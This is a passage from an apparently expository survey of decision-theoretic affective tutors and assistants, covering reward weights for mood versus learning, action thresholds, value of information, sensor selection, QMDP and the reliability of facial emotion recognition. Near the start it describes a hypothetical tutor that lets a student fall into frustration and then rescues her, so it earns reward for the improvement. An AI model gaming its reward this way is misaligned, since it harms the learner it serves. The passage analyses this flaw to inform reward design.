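The right-hand side is an average of all later moods, with more weight on earlier ones, minus a constant. An agent that maximises discounted changes over a long enough run therefore behaves as though its designer had chosen average mood as the goal, because an earlier improvement counts for more and also gives the student longer in the better mood.

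All of this depends on subtracting falls in $m$. A designer might prefer to reward improvements and ignore falls, perhaps because students get frustrated for reasons that aren't the tutor's fault. The reward at each step is then $\max(0,\, m_{t+1} - m_t)$. If a student at 0.6 is about to get stuck and the tutor helps at once, she stays at 0.6 and the tutor earns nothing. If the tutor waits until she has fallen to 0.2 and then brings her back to 0.6, it earns 0.4. Repeating this cycle on five problems earns 2.0, although she ends where she began and has spent much of the lesson upset. If falls were subtracted, each cycle would earn zero.

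An agent that looks only one step ahead can't plan a rescue like this, because the drop in mood and the recovery happen at different steps. But it also has no reason to prevent the drop, because a drop and no change both score zero.

### Where the weights come from

The user's mood may be one of many goals. Murray and VanLehn's *DT Tutor* (2000) describes a system that coaches students through calculus problems. The system considers the student's knowledge, focus of attention, independence and morale, along with the relevance of the tutor's action and the coherence of the dialogue. The last two are properties of what the tutor does, so the system weighs morale against how well it converses as well as against learning.

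If a designer combined six such components in a weighted sum, the weights would have to add up to 1, which leaves five numbers to choose. Each weight depends on the scale of its component, as in the drill example. The components may also overlap. Working independently may raise a student's morale, so a designer who values independence only because it lifts morale would count morale twice.

Conati notes in *Modeling Students' Emotions to Improve Learning with Educational Games* that the work on DT Tutor included a morale variable but didn't describe in detail how the system assessed it. Murray, VanLehn and Mostow (2004) later tested the approach for calculus and elementary reading in *Looking Ahead to Select Tutorial Actions*. They used simulated students because the action selector wasn't yet built into a complete tutor, and checked whether its choices were rational, resembled those of human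 tutors and came fast enough for real use. This is a reasonable test of the action selector, but it can't show that a given weight on morale is right, because an action is "rational" here only relative to the weights the designers picked.

*Incorporating an Affective Behavior Model into an Educational Game* (Hernández, Sucar and Conati, 2009) describes a model that controls Merlin, a cartoon wizard who helps players of Prime Climb, a game about factorising numbers. Each of Merlin's actions pairs a verbal hint, which mainly targets learning, with an animation, which mainly targets mood. After every move by the pupil, a dynamic decision network predicts how the available actions would change her knowledge and emotions. It computes one utility for the improvement in knowledge and another for the improvement in emotion, then takes their weighted sum. Educators can use the weights to express their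 own preferences. The paper doesn't specify the utility of an action that would make the pupil feel worse.

Eleven mathematics teachers, with almost 18 years of experience on average, watched a five-minute video of one pupil playing. After each move they rated the pupil's emotions with sliders, chose a hint and an animation for Merlin, and said how they thought the choice would help. Hernández and colleagues assumed that teachers choose actions they believe will improve mood and knowledge, and used these reports to set the network's probabilities. For example, when the pupil made a correct move but didn't seem to understand why, teachers often chose a hint that confirmed the move and explained the factors. In the network, giving such a pupil that hint produces a fixed percentage increase in the probability that the pupil knows the factors.

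The probabilities therefore describe teachers' expectations, which nobody checked against what happened to pupils. *A Model of Affect and Learning for Intelligent Tutors* (Hernández, Arroyo-Figueroa and Sucar, 2015) lists pupils' average emotional state when teachers picked each animation. Joy averaged 90.6 out of 100 when they had Merlin display a trophy, and 23.7 when they had him straighten up and raise his eyebrows. These averages helped to set the animations' utilities, which creates a further problem for the emotional half. The averages show which mood an animation suits, while the utility is supposed to measure how much the mood improves, and a pupil whose joy is already at 90.6 can gain little more from a trophy.

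Neither paper gives the numerical weights. The later one reports a survey, by then expanded to 20 teachers, that asked whether knowledge or affect mattered more to them. Ten called the two equally important, six chose knowledge and four chose affect. An answer of "equally important" doesn't establish that $w = 0.5$, because the effect of a weight depends on the mood scale. In the earlier example, an agent with $w = 0.5$ would choose the game over the drill. If the mood scale were half as sensitive, the switching point would fall to about 0.38, and the same agent would choose the drill. The teachers' disagreement is a good reason to let each school set its own weights.

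### A trial with 62 pupils

Hernández and colleagues tested the model at a school in Mexico. They randomly divided the pupils in each of four grades into two groups. The control group played a version of Prime Climb that tracked knowledge and gave verbal hints without animations. The experimental group played with the affective behaviour model. All pupils played for 40 minutes and took short factorisation tests, marked out of 5, before and after.

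| Grade | Average age | Control: pupils | Control: average gain | Affective model: pupils | Affective model: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary 6** | 11.9 | 8 | 0.63 | 9 | 1.44 |
| **Secondary 1** | 12.6 | 10 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| **Secondary 2** | 13.8 | 6 | −0.33 | 5 | −0.40 |
| **Secondary 3** | 14.8 | 7 | −0.43 | 7 | 0.14 |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in primary 6, with a p-value of 0.04 in the first paper and 0.05 in the second, which used a different test. In the three secondary grades the model had no detectable effect, and in secondary 2 the experimental group did slightly worse. Across all 62 pupils, the average gain works out at about 0.55 marks with the model and 0.07 without it.

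The result for primary 6 is encouraging but fragile. It depends on 17 children, and with four grades tested separately, there is a nearly 19% chance that at least one would reach the 0.05 level even if the model had no effect. Hernández and colleagues suggest that older pupils made less effort because factorisation was no longer on their exams, but they say they have no evidence for this. The 2015 paper also rules out a ceiling effect. That seems right for secondary 1, where pupils began at around 3 out of 5, but it is less convincing for secondary 3, where the two groups began at 4.3 and 4.0.

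Even if the gain is real, it is hard to attribute it to weighing mood against learning. The control group had no animations, so a wizard with randomly chosen animations might have done just as well. A better comparison would have given both groups animations and varied how the software chose them. Running the same model with two different weights on mood would also have helped, since the trial can't show whether any weight is better than none.

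The trial didn't measure the pupils' moods either. Those who played with the model said they found Merlin's movements funny and felt he was helping them learn, while most of the control group weren't sure whether he helped. That suggests they liked him, but a questionnaire after the game can't show whether they felt less shame after a fall. The model's estimates of emotion may also have been rough, because its personality tests didn't suit children and so it started every pupil from averages collected from 58 university students.

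### Rewarding social consistency

BayesAct, the system in the paper by Hoey and colleagues, bases the emotional part of its utility on affect control theory, from sociology, rather than on a good mood. According to the theory, people who share a culture also share feelings about kinds of people and kinds of behaviour, and they act to keep events in line with those feelings. Surveys measure the feelings on three scales from −4.3 to 4.3: evaluation (how good), potency (how powerful) and activity (how lively). English speakers rate a professor at 1.7, 1.8 and 0.5, and a student at 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2.

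If a professor yells at a student, he seems less nice than professors usually do, slightly less powerful and a good deal more agitated. Deflection measures how far such impressions depart from the shared feelings:

$$D = \sum_i w_i (f_i - \tau_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is a shared feeling and $\tau_i$ is the impression after the event. The sum has nine terms, one for each of three scales for the person acting, the behaviour and the person on the receiving end. The weights $w_i$ are usually all 1. If the yelling professor now comes across as −0.3, 1.3 and 1.5, his three terms add up to 2.0² + 0.5² + 1.0² = 5.25. Advising the student would have produced much less deflection, because people expect professors to give advice.

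The agent infers the user's social identity from how the user behaves. In simulations where two such agents met as strangers, their estimates normally came close to the truth within about 15 steps. The agent then chooses what to do and also in what manner to do it. A tutor can command a student to try an exercise or merely suggest it, and the better choice depends on who the student is. The reward is a sum:

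$$R = R_x + R_s, \qquad R_s \propto -D$$

The first term covers the task, such as getting the student to pass a test, and the second penalises deflection. Hoey and colleagues say the relative weighting of the two terms needs further investigation.

An agent can keep deflection low without making its user happy. If it took him for a shoplifter, for example, it could do so by treating him coldly. Reducing deflection should still usually help, because the theory holds that people find deflection unpleasant and try to avoid it.

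Their tutor for graduate-school entrance exams adds the two terms. This is still a choice of weights, because one point of deflection then counts as much as one point of task reward. The task term is minus the squared distance between the student's skill level and 2, on a scale with three levels, so being one level off lowers the reward by 1 point. Average deflection in the pilot was 2.9, so the social term may well have carried more weight than the task. The model also assumes that students improve less when deflection is high, so even without $R_s$, a tutor that planned for the student's progress would have some reason to keep deflection down.

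Ten people used this tutor and ten used a control version, for 20 minutes on average. Both versions chose exercise difficulty by the same rule, but the control picked its emotional remarks at random from the same set. The BayesAct tutor scored significantly better on six of ten survey questions. For instance, users found its dialogue simpler and more natural, and its responses less awkward. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they enjoyed using the tutor or how emotionally connected they felt.

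Random remarks are a weak baseline. They ranged from "Great going! Here's another one" to "I wonder if you are just too stupid for this", so a simple rule that excluded insults might have closed much of the gap. Average deflection was also lower with BayesAct, at 2.9 against 4.5, but the agent chose its remarks to reduce deflection. Users of the BayesAct tutor were more inclined to believe that it would improve their skills in the long term. Nobody tested whether it did, so the pilot provides little evidence about the task half of the reward.

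The second application helps people with Alzheimer's disease to wash their hands. An earlier system, COACH, watched them at the sink and played a recorded prompt when they got stuck, always in the same tone. In simulations by Hoey and colleagues, a fixed tone worked as well as BayesAct for users who saw themselves as a "patient", but significantly worse for those who saw themselves as an "elder" or a "boss". However, the simulated users were programmed to get confused by prompts that caused high deflection, so an agent designed to reduce deflection was bound to have an advantage.

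For *An Assistive Handwashing System with Emotional Intelligence*, Lin (2014) built a working prototype that tracks the user's hands with a camera and estimates from their movements how powerful and how active the user feels. Lin tested it in a laboratory with actors rather than patients. It ran in real time, gave some practical help, and adjusted its prompts to the user's emotion to some extent. For example, users who came across as powerful were more likely to get prompts in a less forceful tone. A test with actors can't show whether the gentler tone would help a person with dementia finish washing sooner or feel better while doing it. Lin also acknowledges that it wasn't yet clear how best to tune prompts to a user.

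## Choosing an action from an uncertain estimate

Once the designer has set the utilities, the arithmetic tutor still has to act on a probability that the student is frustrated. We assume here that its probabilities are right: of all the students it rates 40% likely to be frustrated, 40% are. Biased or overconfident estimates cause separate problems. The tutor has to determine how probable frustration must be before a hint is worthwhile, and whether to gather more information before deciding.

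### The threshold for acting

In the arithmetic tutor's table, waiting is worth 0 with a calm student and −10 with a frustrated one, and a hint is worth −4 and −2. If $p$ is the probability of frustration, then

$$EU(\text{wait}) = -10p$$

$$EU(\text{hint}) = -4(1-p) - 2p = -4 + 2p$$

The two are equal at $p = 1/3$. Below that the tutor should wait, and above it the tutor should give the hint.

The same result follows from two differences. A needless hint costs $C = 0 - (-4) = 4$, and a needed one brings a benefit of $B = -2 - (-10) = 8$. The hint gains $B$ with probability $p$ and loses $C$ with probability $1-p$, so it is worthwhile when $pB > (1-p)C$. That gives the threshold

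$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+B} = \frac{4}{4+8} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The prior probability of 0.3 is just below this, so a tutor with no other evidence waits.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz derives the threshold for LookOut, a program that offers to open the user's calendar when an email seems to be about a meeting. The hidden variable is the user's goal rather than an emotion, but the four utilities have the same roles. Horvitz plots the expected utility of acting and of not acting as two straight lines, and the threshold is where they cross. The lines can move with the situation. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted calendar window is then worse, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help is worse. Similarly, a tutor could use a higher $C$ while the student is typing.

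The severity of frustration does not by itself determine the decision. Suppose hints barely work, so a frustrated student who gets one has a utility of −9 instead of −2. The benefit drops to 1 and the threshold rises to 4/5. Without a hint she is as miserable as before, but the tutor now needs much stronger evidence that she is frustrated before giving one, because it would help her so little. This follows from counting only what the hint changes, though it may look callous.

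A designer can also choose a threshold directly, which implies a ratio of harm to benefit. In *Active Affective State Detection and User Assistance*, Li and Ji simulate a computer operator who may be fatigued, nervous or confused, and their system helps when its smoothed estimate of one of these states passes 0.8. If the estimate is read as a probability, this threshold implies that needless help is four times as bad as needed help is good. That could be reasonable for a pop-up window. But Li and Ji open their paper with drivers who have accidents because they are tired or confused, and for a driver falling asleep, needless help surely does less harm than needed help does good. Liao, Ji and colleagues later called the hand-set threshold a limitation and derived the decision from utilities.

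Another option is to let the user set the threshold for offering help. In the Lumière prototype for Excel, Horvitz and colleagues gave the help window a "volume control" that did this. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and closed. The Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped in Office 97 drew on this research but left out automatic help based on the probability of need, so users saw the system's inferences only when they asked for help.

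### Acting on the most likely emotion

A simpler rule is to pick the most likely emotion and treat it as certain. With two possible emotions, this puts the threshold at 1/2, whatever the utilities are.

Suppose the probability of frustration, $p$, is 0.4. Calm is more likely, so a tutor that follows this rule waits, with an expected utility of −4. Giving the hint has an expected utility of −3.2. The rule loses 0.8 because it does not account for the fact that missing a frustrated student loses twice as much utility as bothering a calm one. When $p$ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the loss is $12p - 4$, which approaches 2 as $p$ approaches 1/2. Outside that range, the rule leads to the same choice as maximizing expected utility.

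Whether this matters depends on how often the probability falls in that range. The tutor's detector, which fires for 80% of frustrated students and 20% of calm ones, moves the probability from 0.3 to either 0.63 or 0.10. Both are outside the range, so the simpler rule does no harm. A weaker detector, which fires for 60% of frustrated students and 30% of calm ones, raises the probability only to 0.46 when it fires. With this detector, a tutor that acts on the most likely emotion never gives a hint, so its average utility is −3, the same as with no detector. A tutor that uses the threshold of 1/3 gives a hint whenever the detector fires, and averages −2.4.

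The rule can do worse when there are more emotions. Suppose the student may also be confused, and a hint helps with confusion exactly as much as with frustration. The tutor's belief is 0.4 for calm, 0.3 for frustrated and 0.3 for confused. Calm is the most likely state, so the tutor waits, although there is a 60% chance that the student needs help. The expected utility is −6 for waiting and −2.8 for the hint. If the designer had merged frustrated and confused into one state called "stuck", the same rule would have chosen the hint. Merging states does not change an action's expected utility, as long as the action has the same utility in each of them.

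Help for one emotion can make another worse. In Li and Ji's simulation, a warning suits a tired operator but may add to confusion. When the simulated operator was nervous, the system estimated nervousness at 0.85 and confusion at 0.75. The expected utility was 0.68 for emphasising the important information, −0.13 for simplifying the display and −0.38 for a warning. Averaging over the emotions lets confusion, as well as nervousness, count for or against each kind of help. A system that acted only on the emotion with the highest estimate would have made the same choice here, but partly by luck, because it would have ignored the confusion.

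### What a detector is worth

The tutor could also switch on the detector to update its probability before acting. The gain in expected utility from doing so is the detector's value of information.

With a prior of 0.3, the detector fires with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Of that, 0.24 comes from frustrated students, so the probability of frustration when the detector fires is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. When it doesn't fire, the probability is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10.

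| Detector | Probability of this reading | Probability of frustration | Best action | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fires** | 0.38 | 0.63 | Hint | −2.74 |
| **Stays silent** | 0.62 | 0.10 | Wait | −0.97 |

The tutor's expected utility with the detector is −1.64, averaged over the readings according to how often each occurs. Without the detector, the tutor's best action is to wait, which has an expected utility of −3. The detector therefore raises expected utility by 1.36, and the tutor should use it if running it reduces utility by less than that.

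With a perfect detector, the tutor would give a hint to every frustrated student and leave every calm one alone. Its expected utility would be 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 0 = −0.6, which is 2.4 higher than its best choice without a detector. The real detector's errors reduce that gain by 1.04, with 0.06 × 8 = 0.48 from missing frustrated students and 0.14 × 4 = 0.56 from giving calm students needless hints.

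A reading has value only if it can change what the tutor does. If the program is going well and only 10% of students are frustrated, a detector that fires raises the probability of frustration to 0.31. This is still below the 1/3 threshold for giving the hint, so the tutor waits either way and the detector is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing if 70% of students are frustrated, because the probability is still 0.37 when the detector does not fire, and the tutor gives the hint either way. For this detector and these utilities, the value is positive only when the prior is between 1/9 and 2/3. It peaks at 1.6 when the prior is 1/3, where the tutor would have no reason to prefer either action without a reading.

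Before counting its cost, a detector can't have a negative value, because the tutor can ignore it. This assumes the tutor's probabilities are right. A tutor that is wrong about how often its detector fires could do worse with it than without it.

### Choosing among sensors

A system with a camera, a heart-rate sensor and a pressure-sensitive mouse has to decide which of them to run. Liao and colleagues use the value of information for this. For a set of sensors $S$, their criterion is

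$$VOI(S) = \sum_{e} P(e) \max_{d} \Big[\sum_{s} P(s \mid e)\, g(s,d) + c(d)\Big] - \max_{d} \Big[\sum_{s} P(s)\, g(s,d) + c(d)\Big] - K(S)$$

Here $e$ is a possible set of readings, $d$ is the assistance, $g$ and $c$ are the utility terms for the assistance's fit and cost, and $K(S)$ is the total cost of running the sensors. The first part is the expected utility if the system reads the sensors and then picks the best assistance for what they show. The second is the expected utility of the best assistance chosen without those readings. For the arithmetic tutor's detector, the difference between the two is 1.36. The system turns on the set of sensors with the highest value, or none if no set has a positive value.

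Comparing every set of sensors quickly becomes impractical, because each extra sensor doubles the number of sets. Twenty sensors can form more than a million. Liao and colleagues therefore use a greedy approximation. They calculate the value of each sensor alone, rank the sensors by value, and take the first $m$, choosing $m$ by trial and error. They report that the result is usually the best set of that size or smaller.

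The greedy method can go wrong in two ways. If two cameras always give the same reading, both may rank near the top even though the second adds nothing to the first. The method can also miss sensors that are useful only together. In the earlier example, where 10% of students in the class are frustrated, one detector was worthless. Adding a second with the same error rates makes the pair useful if their errors are independent given the student's emotion. When both fire, the probability of frustration is 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.036) = 0.64, and the tutor should give a hint. Both fire 10% of the time, and the hint then gains 3.68 over waiting, so the pair is worth about 0.37. But a greedy system turns on neither detector because it values each one alone at zero before cost.

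Li and Ji instead score a sensor by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the emotion (its mutual information with the emotion), combined with its cost. In the class with 10% frustration, one detector provides about 0.1 bits, so the system might run it even though no single reading could change the action. This is wasteful for a single decision, but a system that collects slightly informative readings could end up with two that together justify a hint.

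In Li and Ji's simulation, the system usually identified the operator's state faster with chosen sensors than with random ones. Using one sensor per time step, it reached a level of 0.8 for fatigue after 5 steps with chosen sensors and 7 with random ones. For confusion, it took 6 steps with chosen sensors and 16 with random ones. For nervousness, it took 14 steps with chosen sensors, and random selection hadn't reached the level when the simulation ended after 25. But each simulated sensor always showed its most probable sign for the operator's true state, so the evidence was much cleaner than a real camera would provide. They also set every sensor's cost to zero, so the system chose sensors only to reduce uncertainty.

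In the runs that Li and Ji list, the system chose only three sensors, two for eyelid movement and one for gaze. Random selection sometimes caught up later, perhaps because it used a wider range of signs. When Li and Ji barred the system from using the same sensor twice in a row, its later estimates of fatigue and nervousness improved, but its estimates of confusion were worse from the start.

Liao and colleagues tested their criterion on a simulated user whose stress ranged from 0 to 1. The user produced signs of stress, the system received a noisy version of them from the sensors it had chosen, and its assistance then changed the user's stress. The average recognition error was about 0.02 with chosen sensors and 0.07 with random ones. In a run of 150 steps, the system gave occasional warnings and stress stayed moderate. When the researchers set the penalty for assistance so high that the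 system gave none, stress rose over time.

These good results come from a simulated user with the same structure and parameters as the system's own model, so its stress changed and warnings worked as the model predicted. The simulation is a fair check that the calculations work when the model is right, but it provides no evidence that the model is right or that warnings calm real people.

Comparing average utility would also have been more useful than comparing recognition error. The criterion is meant to improve the choice of assistance, so a more accurate estimate has no value under it if it leads to the same assistance. A third condition in which the system always used the same well-chosen sensors would have helped too, since Li and Ji's results suggest that a fixed set might do nearly as well as choosing again at each step.

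Liao and colleagues also tested recognition on people, who did arithmetic and letter tasks at varying speeds. Estimates from chosen signs generally followed stress more closely than estimates from random ones, although the measure of true stress was an estimate based on workload. For this test, they set the penalty for assisting so high that the system only monitored. Taken literally, their criterion then gives every sensor a value of zero, before subtracting any penalty for using it, because no reading can change the action. The chosen signs must therefore have done better because they were more informative about stress, not because they affected decisions. The real-time system did not yet fully include assistance, so the complete cycle of choosing sensors, estimating stress and helping had not been tested on real users.

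### Asking the user

The tutor could ask the student whether she is frustrated. Asking is often more accurate than using a camera, but it interrupts her.

Suppose the question costs 1 and the student answers truthfully. The tutor then gives a hint if she is frustrated, for −3 in total, and leaves her alone if she is calm, for −1. The expected utility of asking is

$$EU(\text{ask}) = -3p - (1-p) = -1 - 2p$$

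Asking is better than waiting when $p$ is above 1/8 and better than an immediate hint when $p$ is below 3/4. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 1/3, and the tutor should ask when $p$ is between them. At the prior of 0.3, asking has an expected utility of −1.6, slightly better than the −1.64 from a detector that runs with no utility penalty.

Horvitz's analysis of LookOut adds the option of asking the user in the same way. A question usually annoys a user with no meeting to schedule less than an unwanted calendar does, but it delays a user who does want to schedule one. LookOut therefore has two probability thresholds, a lower one for asking and a higher one for acting, and users can set both. It also waits until the user has had time to read the message, longer for longer messages, because an offer is less disruptive then.

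The more asking lowers utility, the narrower the range of $p$ in which it is worthwhile. If asking lowers utility by 2, the tutor should ask only when $p$ is between 1/4 and 1/2. If it lowers utility by more than about 2.67, the tutor should never ask.

The tutor can use the detector to decide when to ask. If the detector doesn't fire, the probability of frustration is 0.10 and waiting is best. If it fires, the probability is 0.63, and a question that lowers utility by 1 is better than an immediate hint. This policy has an expected utility of −1.46, better than using either the detector or the question alone, and it interrupts the student only 38% of the time. Li and Ji use questions similarly. They regard a direct question as accurate but very intrusive, so their system asks only once, as a final check before it helps.

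Assuming that students answer truthfully is optimistic. Li (2008), in *Integrating User Affective State Assessment in Enhancing HCI*, considers self-report unsuitable for most practical systems, because the interruption may be unacceptable and the reliability of an answer depends on the user's personality and on how the system asks. If a quarter of frustrated students say they are fine, the expected utility of asking at the prior of 0.3 drops from −1.6 to −2.2, which is worse than using the free detector. It would drop by the same amount if everyone told the truth but asking a frustrated student lowered utility by 3 instead of 1. The second case is a problem for the tutor because it can't know how much the question will lower utility until it knows the answer.

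Horvitz, Koch and colleagues (2005), in *Bayesphone*, worked out the value of a question for a mobile phone. The phone decides whether to let a call ring during a meeting on the user's calendar, but it doesn't know whether the user will attend. It can ask beforehand. The expected value of asking is

$$EVI = K_{\text{now}} - \big[P(A)\, K_{\text{attend}} + (1 - P(A))\, K_{\text{absent}}\big] - C_{\text{ask}}$$

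where $P(A)$ is the probability that the user attends. Each $K$ is the expected cost of handling all the calls during the meeting, including both interruptions and calls that go to voicemail. It is calculated with what the phone knows now, with the answer "attending" or with the answer "not attending". The cost of asking is the expected cost of interrupting the user before the meeting. Users state these costs in dollars, as what they would pay to avoid a call at such a time.

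One answer can improve the handling of every call in the meeting, so a question may be worth asking even if it wouldn't be for a single call. Similarly, a tutor could use one answer to guide several hints if the student's frustration lasted long enough. But the student's mood may change within minutes, whereas a person who says she is going to a meeting usually goes.

The evidence for the phone system is slight. Two members of the team used it for four months and said it performed well overall, but it had no formal validation. They could state their costs in under 15 minutes, but labelling past appointments to train the models took about two hours.

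Another approach is to ask most of the questions in advance. *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, describes a system that occasionally asks computer users how interruptible they are during a training phase. It uses the answers to build a model that estimates the cost of an interruption from the user's current activity. Li also considers direct questions useful for training a detector, or in systems where accuracy matters so much that the designer prefers to help only when very sure. A tutor that asked about frustration during the first few lessons could rely more on its detector afterwards, though the questions might make those lessons tiresome.

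### Planning several steps ahead

A reading that is worthless alone can be worth taking if the tutor can take another later. In the class with 10% frustration, one reading was worthless and two were worth about 0.37. Suppose the detector's errors are independent and each reading lowers utility by 0.1. The tutor needs a second reading only if the detector fires the first time, which happens 26% of the time, so the readings lower utility by 0.126 on average and the net gain is about 0.24. A tutor that considers only one reading at a time will never take the first. Liao and colleagues' system looks one step ahead, so it could have this problem. They note that Murray and colleagues' tutor looks several steps ahead.

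A POMDP handles this in principle. Its value function covers every belief the agent might hold:

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, V(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

The last term is the average value of the beliefs $b_{a,o}$ that the agent could hold after taking action $a$ and seeing observation $o$. Asking a question raises this term if it leads to better hints later.

$V$ is difficult to compute because it has to cover a continuous range of beliefs. Even if the agent rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, four emotional states allow 286 different beliefs. If the hidden state also includes five levels of knowledge, there are 20 combinations of emotional state and knowledge level, which allow about 20 million beliefs.

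The number of plans grows even faster, because a plan has to specify what to do after each possible observation. Suppose a system has the six actions available in *Aura* and a face reader with four possible outputs. A two-step plan needs a first action and one action for each of the four readings, which makes five choices and $6^5 = 7{,}776$ possible plans. A three-step plan needs 21 choices, which makes about $2 \times 10^{16}$ possible plans. Exact planning methods can discard plans that are not best for any belief, but in difficult problems too many remain.

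QMDP is a common approximation that avoids most of this work. It starts by solving an easier problem in which the agent can see the student's emotion. This gives a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting with full knowledge from then on. The agent then averages these values over its present belief:

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\, Q(s,a)$$

The approximation takes account of uncertainty about the emotion now, but assumes that it will vanish after one step.

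For example, suppose the arithmetic tutor can choose now between waiting and giving a hint, or delay the choice for a moment. It can ask the student during the delay, which reduces utility by 1, or delay without asking, which leaves utility unchanged and provides no information. After the delay, it must choose. The probability that the student is frustrated is 0.3, and the student's emotion doesn't change during the delay.

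| First move | True expected utility | QMDP's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Decide now to wait** | −3 | −3 |
| **Decide now to give a hint** | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| **Hold off, then decide** | −3 | −0.6 |
| **Ask, then decide** | −1.6 | −1.6 |

QMDP values the question correctly but overvalues holding off, because it assumes that holding off will reveal the emotion just as well and without a penalty. The tutor holds off, learns nothing, and then waits, which has an expected utility of −3. That is 1.4 lower than the expected utility of asking, even with the penalty for the question included. Without a deadline the tutor would do even worse, because it would hold off repeatedly, always expecting to know the emotion a moment later.

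In this sense, a QMDP agent never gives up reward to gain information. If two actions have the same effect on the student, it chooses the one with the higher immediate reward, regardless of what each would reveal. It may still ask a question for the wrong reason. If holding off had an immediate reward of −2 because the student was stuck, the agent would estimate the value of holding off at −2.6 and that of the question at −1.6, so it would ask. But it would put the same value on a question in a language the student couldn't read, because it expects to know her emotion by the next step whichever action it takes.

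QMDP's assumption does less harm when the agent learns the same amount whatever it does. For example, a camera that is always running provides readings whether the tutor gives a hint or waits. QMDP is then too optimistic about how much the next reading will reveal, but it makes this mistake for every action, so the ranking of actions may well be unaffected. QMDP alone is not enough for a tutor that can ask questions or switch sensors on and off. One fix that takes fairly little computation is to keep QMDP for hints and calculate the value of each question separately, one step ahead, although this would still miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

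## When the emotion estimate is wrong or overconfident

The rule of giving a hint when the probability of frustration exceeds 1/3 works only if the tutor's probabilities are right. If the tutor assigns a probability of 0.4 to each student in a group but only 20% of them are frustrated, it will follow the rule correctly and still give too many hints. The probabilities depend on the observation model, and designers rarely have good data for it.

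### What a face reveals

Much emotion-reading software assumes that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call this the common view and review the evidence for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They ask how reliably people make the expected face when they feel the emotion, and how rarely they make it when they don't (its specificity). These questions correspond to the two rates in the tutor's observation model, 80% and 20%.

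People make the expected face for an emotion more often than chance would predict, but still not often. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies that Barrett and colleagues cite, the expected face appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average. Among judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 in one study and 25 of 119 in another produced the cheek-raising smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time. Most studies don't report how often a face appears without the emotion, so specificity is largely unknown.

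A tutor also needs to know how often calm students look frustrated. Suppose 19% of frustrated students make a typical frustrated face. If 5% of calm students make it too, seeing the face raises the probability of frustration from 0.3 to 0.62, and the tutor should give a hint. If 17% of calm students make it, the probability rises only to 0.32, and the tutor should wait. Not seeing the face is weak evidence in either case, since even at the 5% rate it lowers the probability only to 0.27.

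Basic-emotion researchers dispute the view that facial expressions are unreliable signs of emotion. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) put the average co-occurrence of emotion and predicted expression at 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included, with a correlation of 0.30 between their intensities. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same analysis. It argues that the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and that it would have been larger if the analysis had not excluded some relevant studies, such as those that measured amusement.

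The two sides are partly applying different standards. A correlation of 0.30 may well be large for social psychology, and it is enough to show that facial expressions and emotions are related. But it means that emotion accounts for about 9% of the variation in facial expression, which gives a tutoring system little basis for judging what one student feels at one moment.

Another reply is that six emotions are too few. *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal issue as the 2019 review, proposes a much larger set. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, tested this approach on 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, from births and funerals to practical jokes. The viewers' reports of what they felt varied along 21 dimensions, and their facial expressions predicted at least 12 of these.

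The faces predicted feelings much better when reactions to a video were averaged over viewers. Predictions of the average feeling then correlated with the reports at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, compared with 0.26 and 0.14 for predictions from a single recording. A film studio testing a trailer could use the averaged predictions, but a tutor has only one student's face to go on. The lower figures are for how well one person's face predicts what viewers in general felt, so they don't directly measure how well it predicts that person's own feelings. The instructions also asked participants to use their faces expressively, which a student doing fractions has no reason to do.

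There is also a dispute over method. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* reports that Barrett and colleagues objected to a related technique used in earlier work on the same videos, suggesting that it favours finding the emotion categories the researchers had specified in advance. This dispute bears on how many emotions there are, but it doesn't make single faces more informative.

### Observers' labels and the user's own report

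An emotion detector's accuracy score usually measures how often its output matches a label. If the label came from someone who watched a recording of the person, the score measures agreement with that observer. Barrett and colleagues complain that researchers often call such agreement "accuracy", although the observer may be wrong about what the person feels.

This makes recent benchmark results hard to apply to a tutor. In *E³mo-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 70.44% on the emotions that people express in single videos and 66.95% on the emotions that videos evoke. When models had to analyse pairs of videos, the best scores fell to about 55%. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) tests models with an open vocabulary rather than a short list of emotions. Models scored 55.6% from video, 54.8% from text and 47.2% from audio, and did better with text and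 video together than with either alone. Voice-only models also lagged in *E³mo-Bench*. A designer can use these scores to decide which sensor to try first, but not to fill in the tutor's observation model, which needs the probability of each reading given what the student feels.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the more relevant comparison for text, between writers' own emotion labels and those given by others. In the study, 123 people labelled 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people and five language models labelled each post from a screenshot. Their labels were scored using F1, which combines the share of the writer's emotions that a reader identifies with the share of the reader's labels that are correct. The average F1 score was 0.40 for the models, 0.32 for people of the same age group,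 gender and race as the writer, and 0.28 for people who differed on at least two of these.

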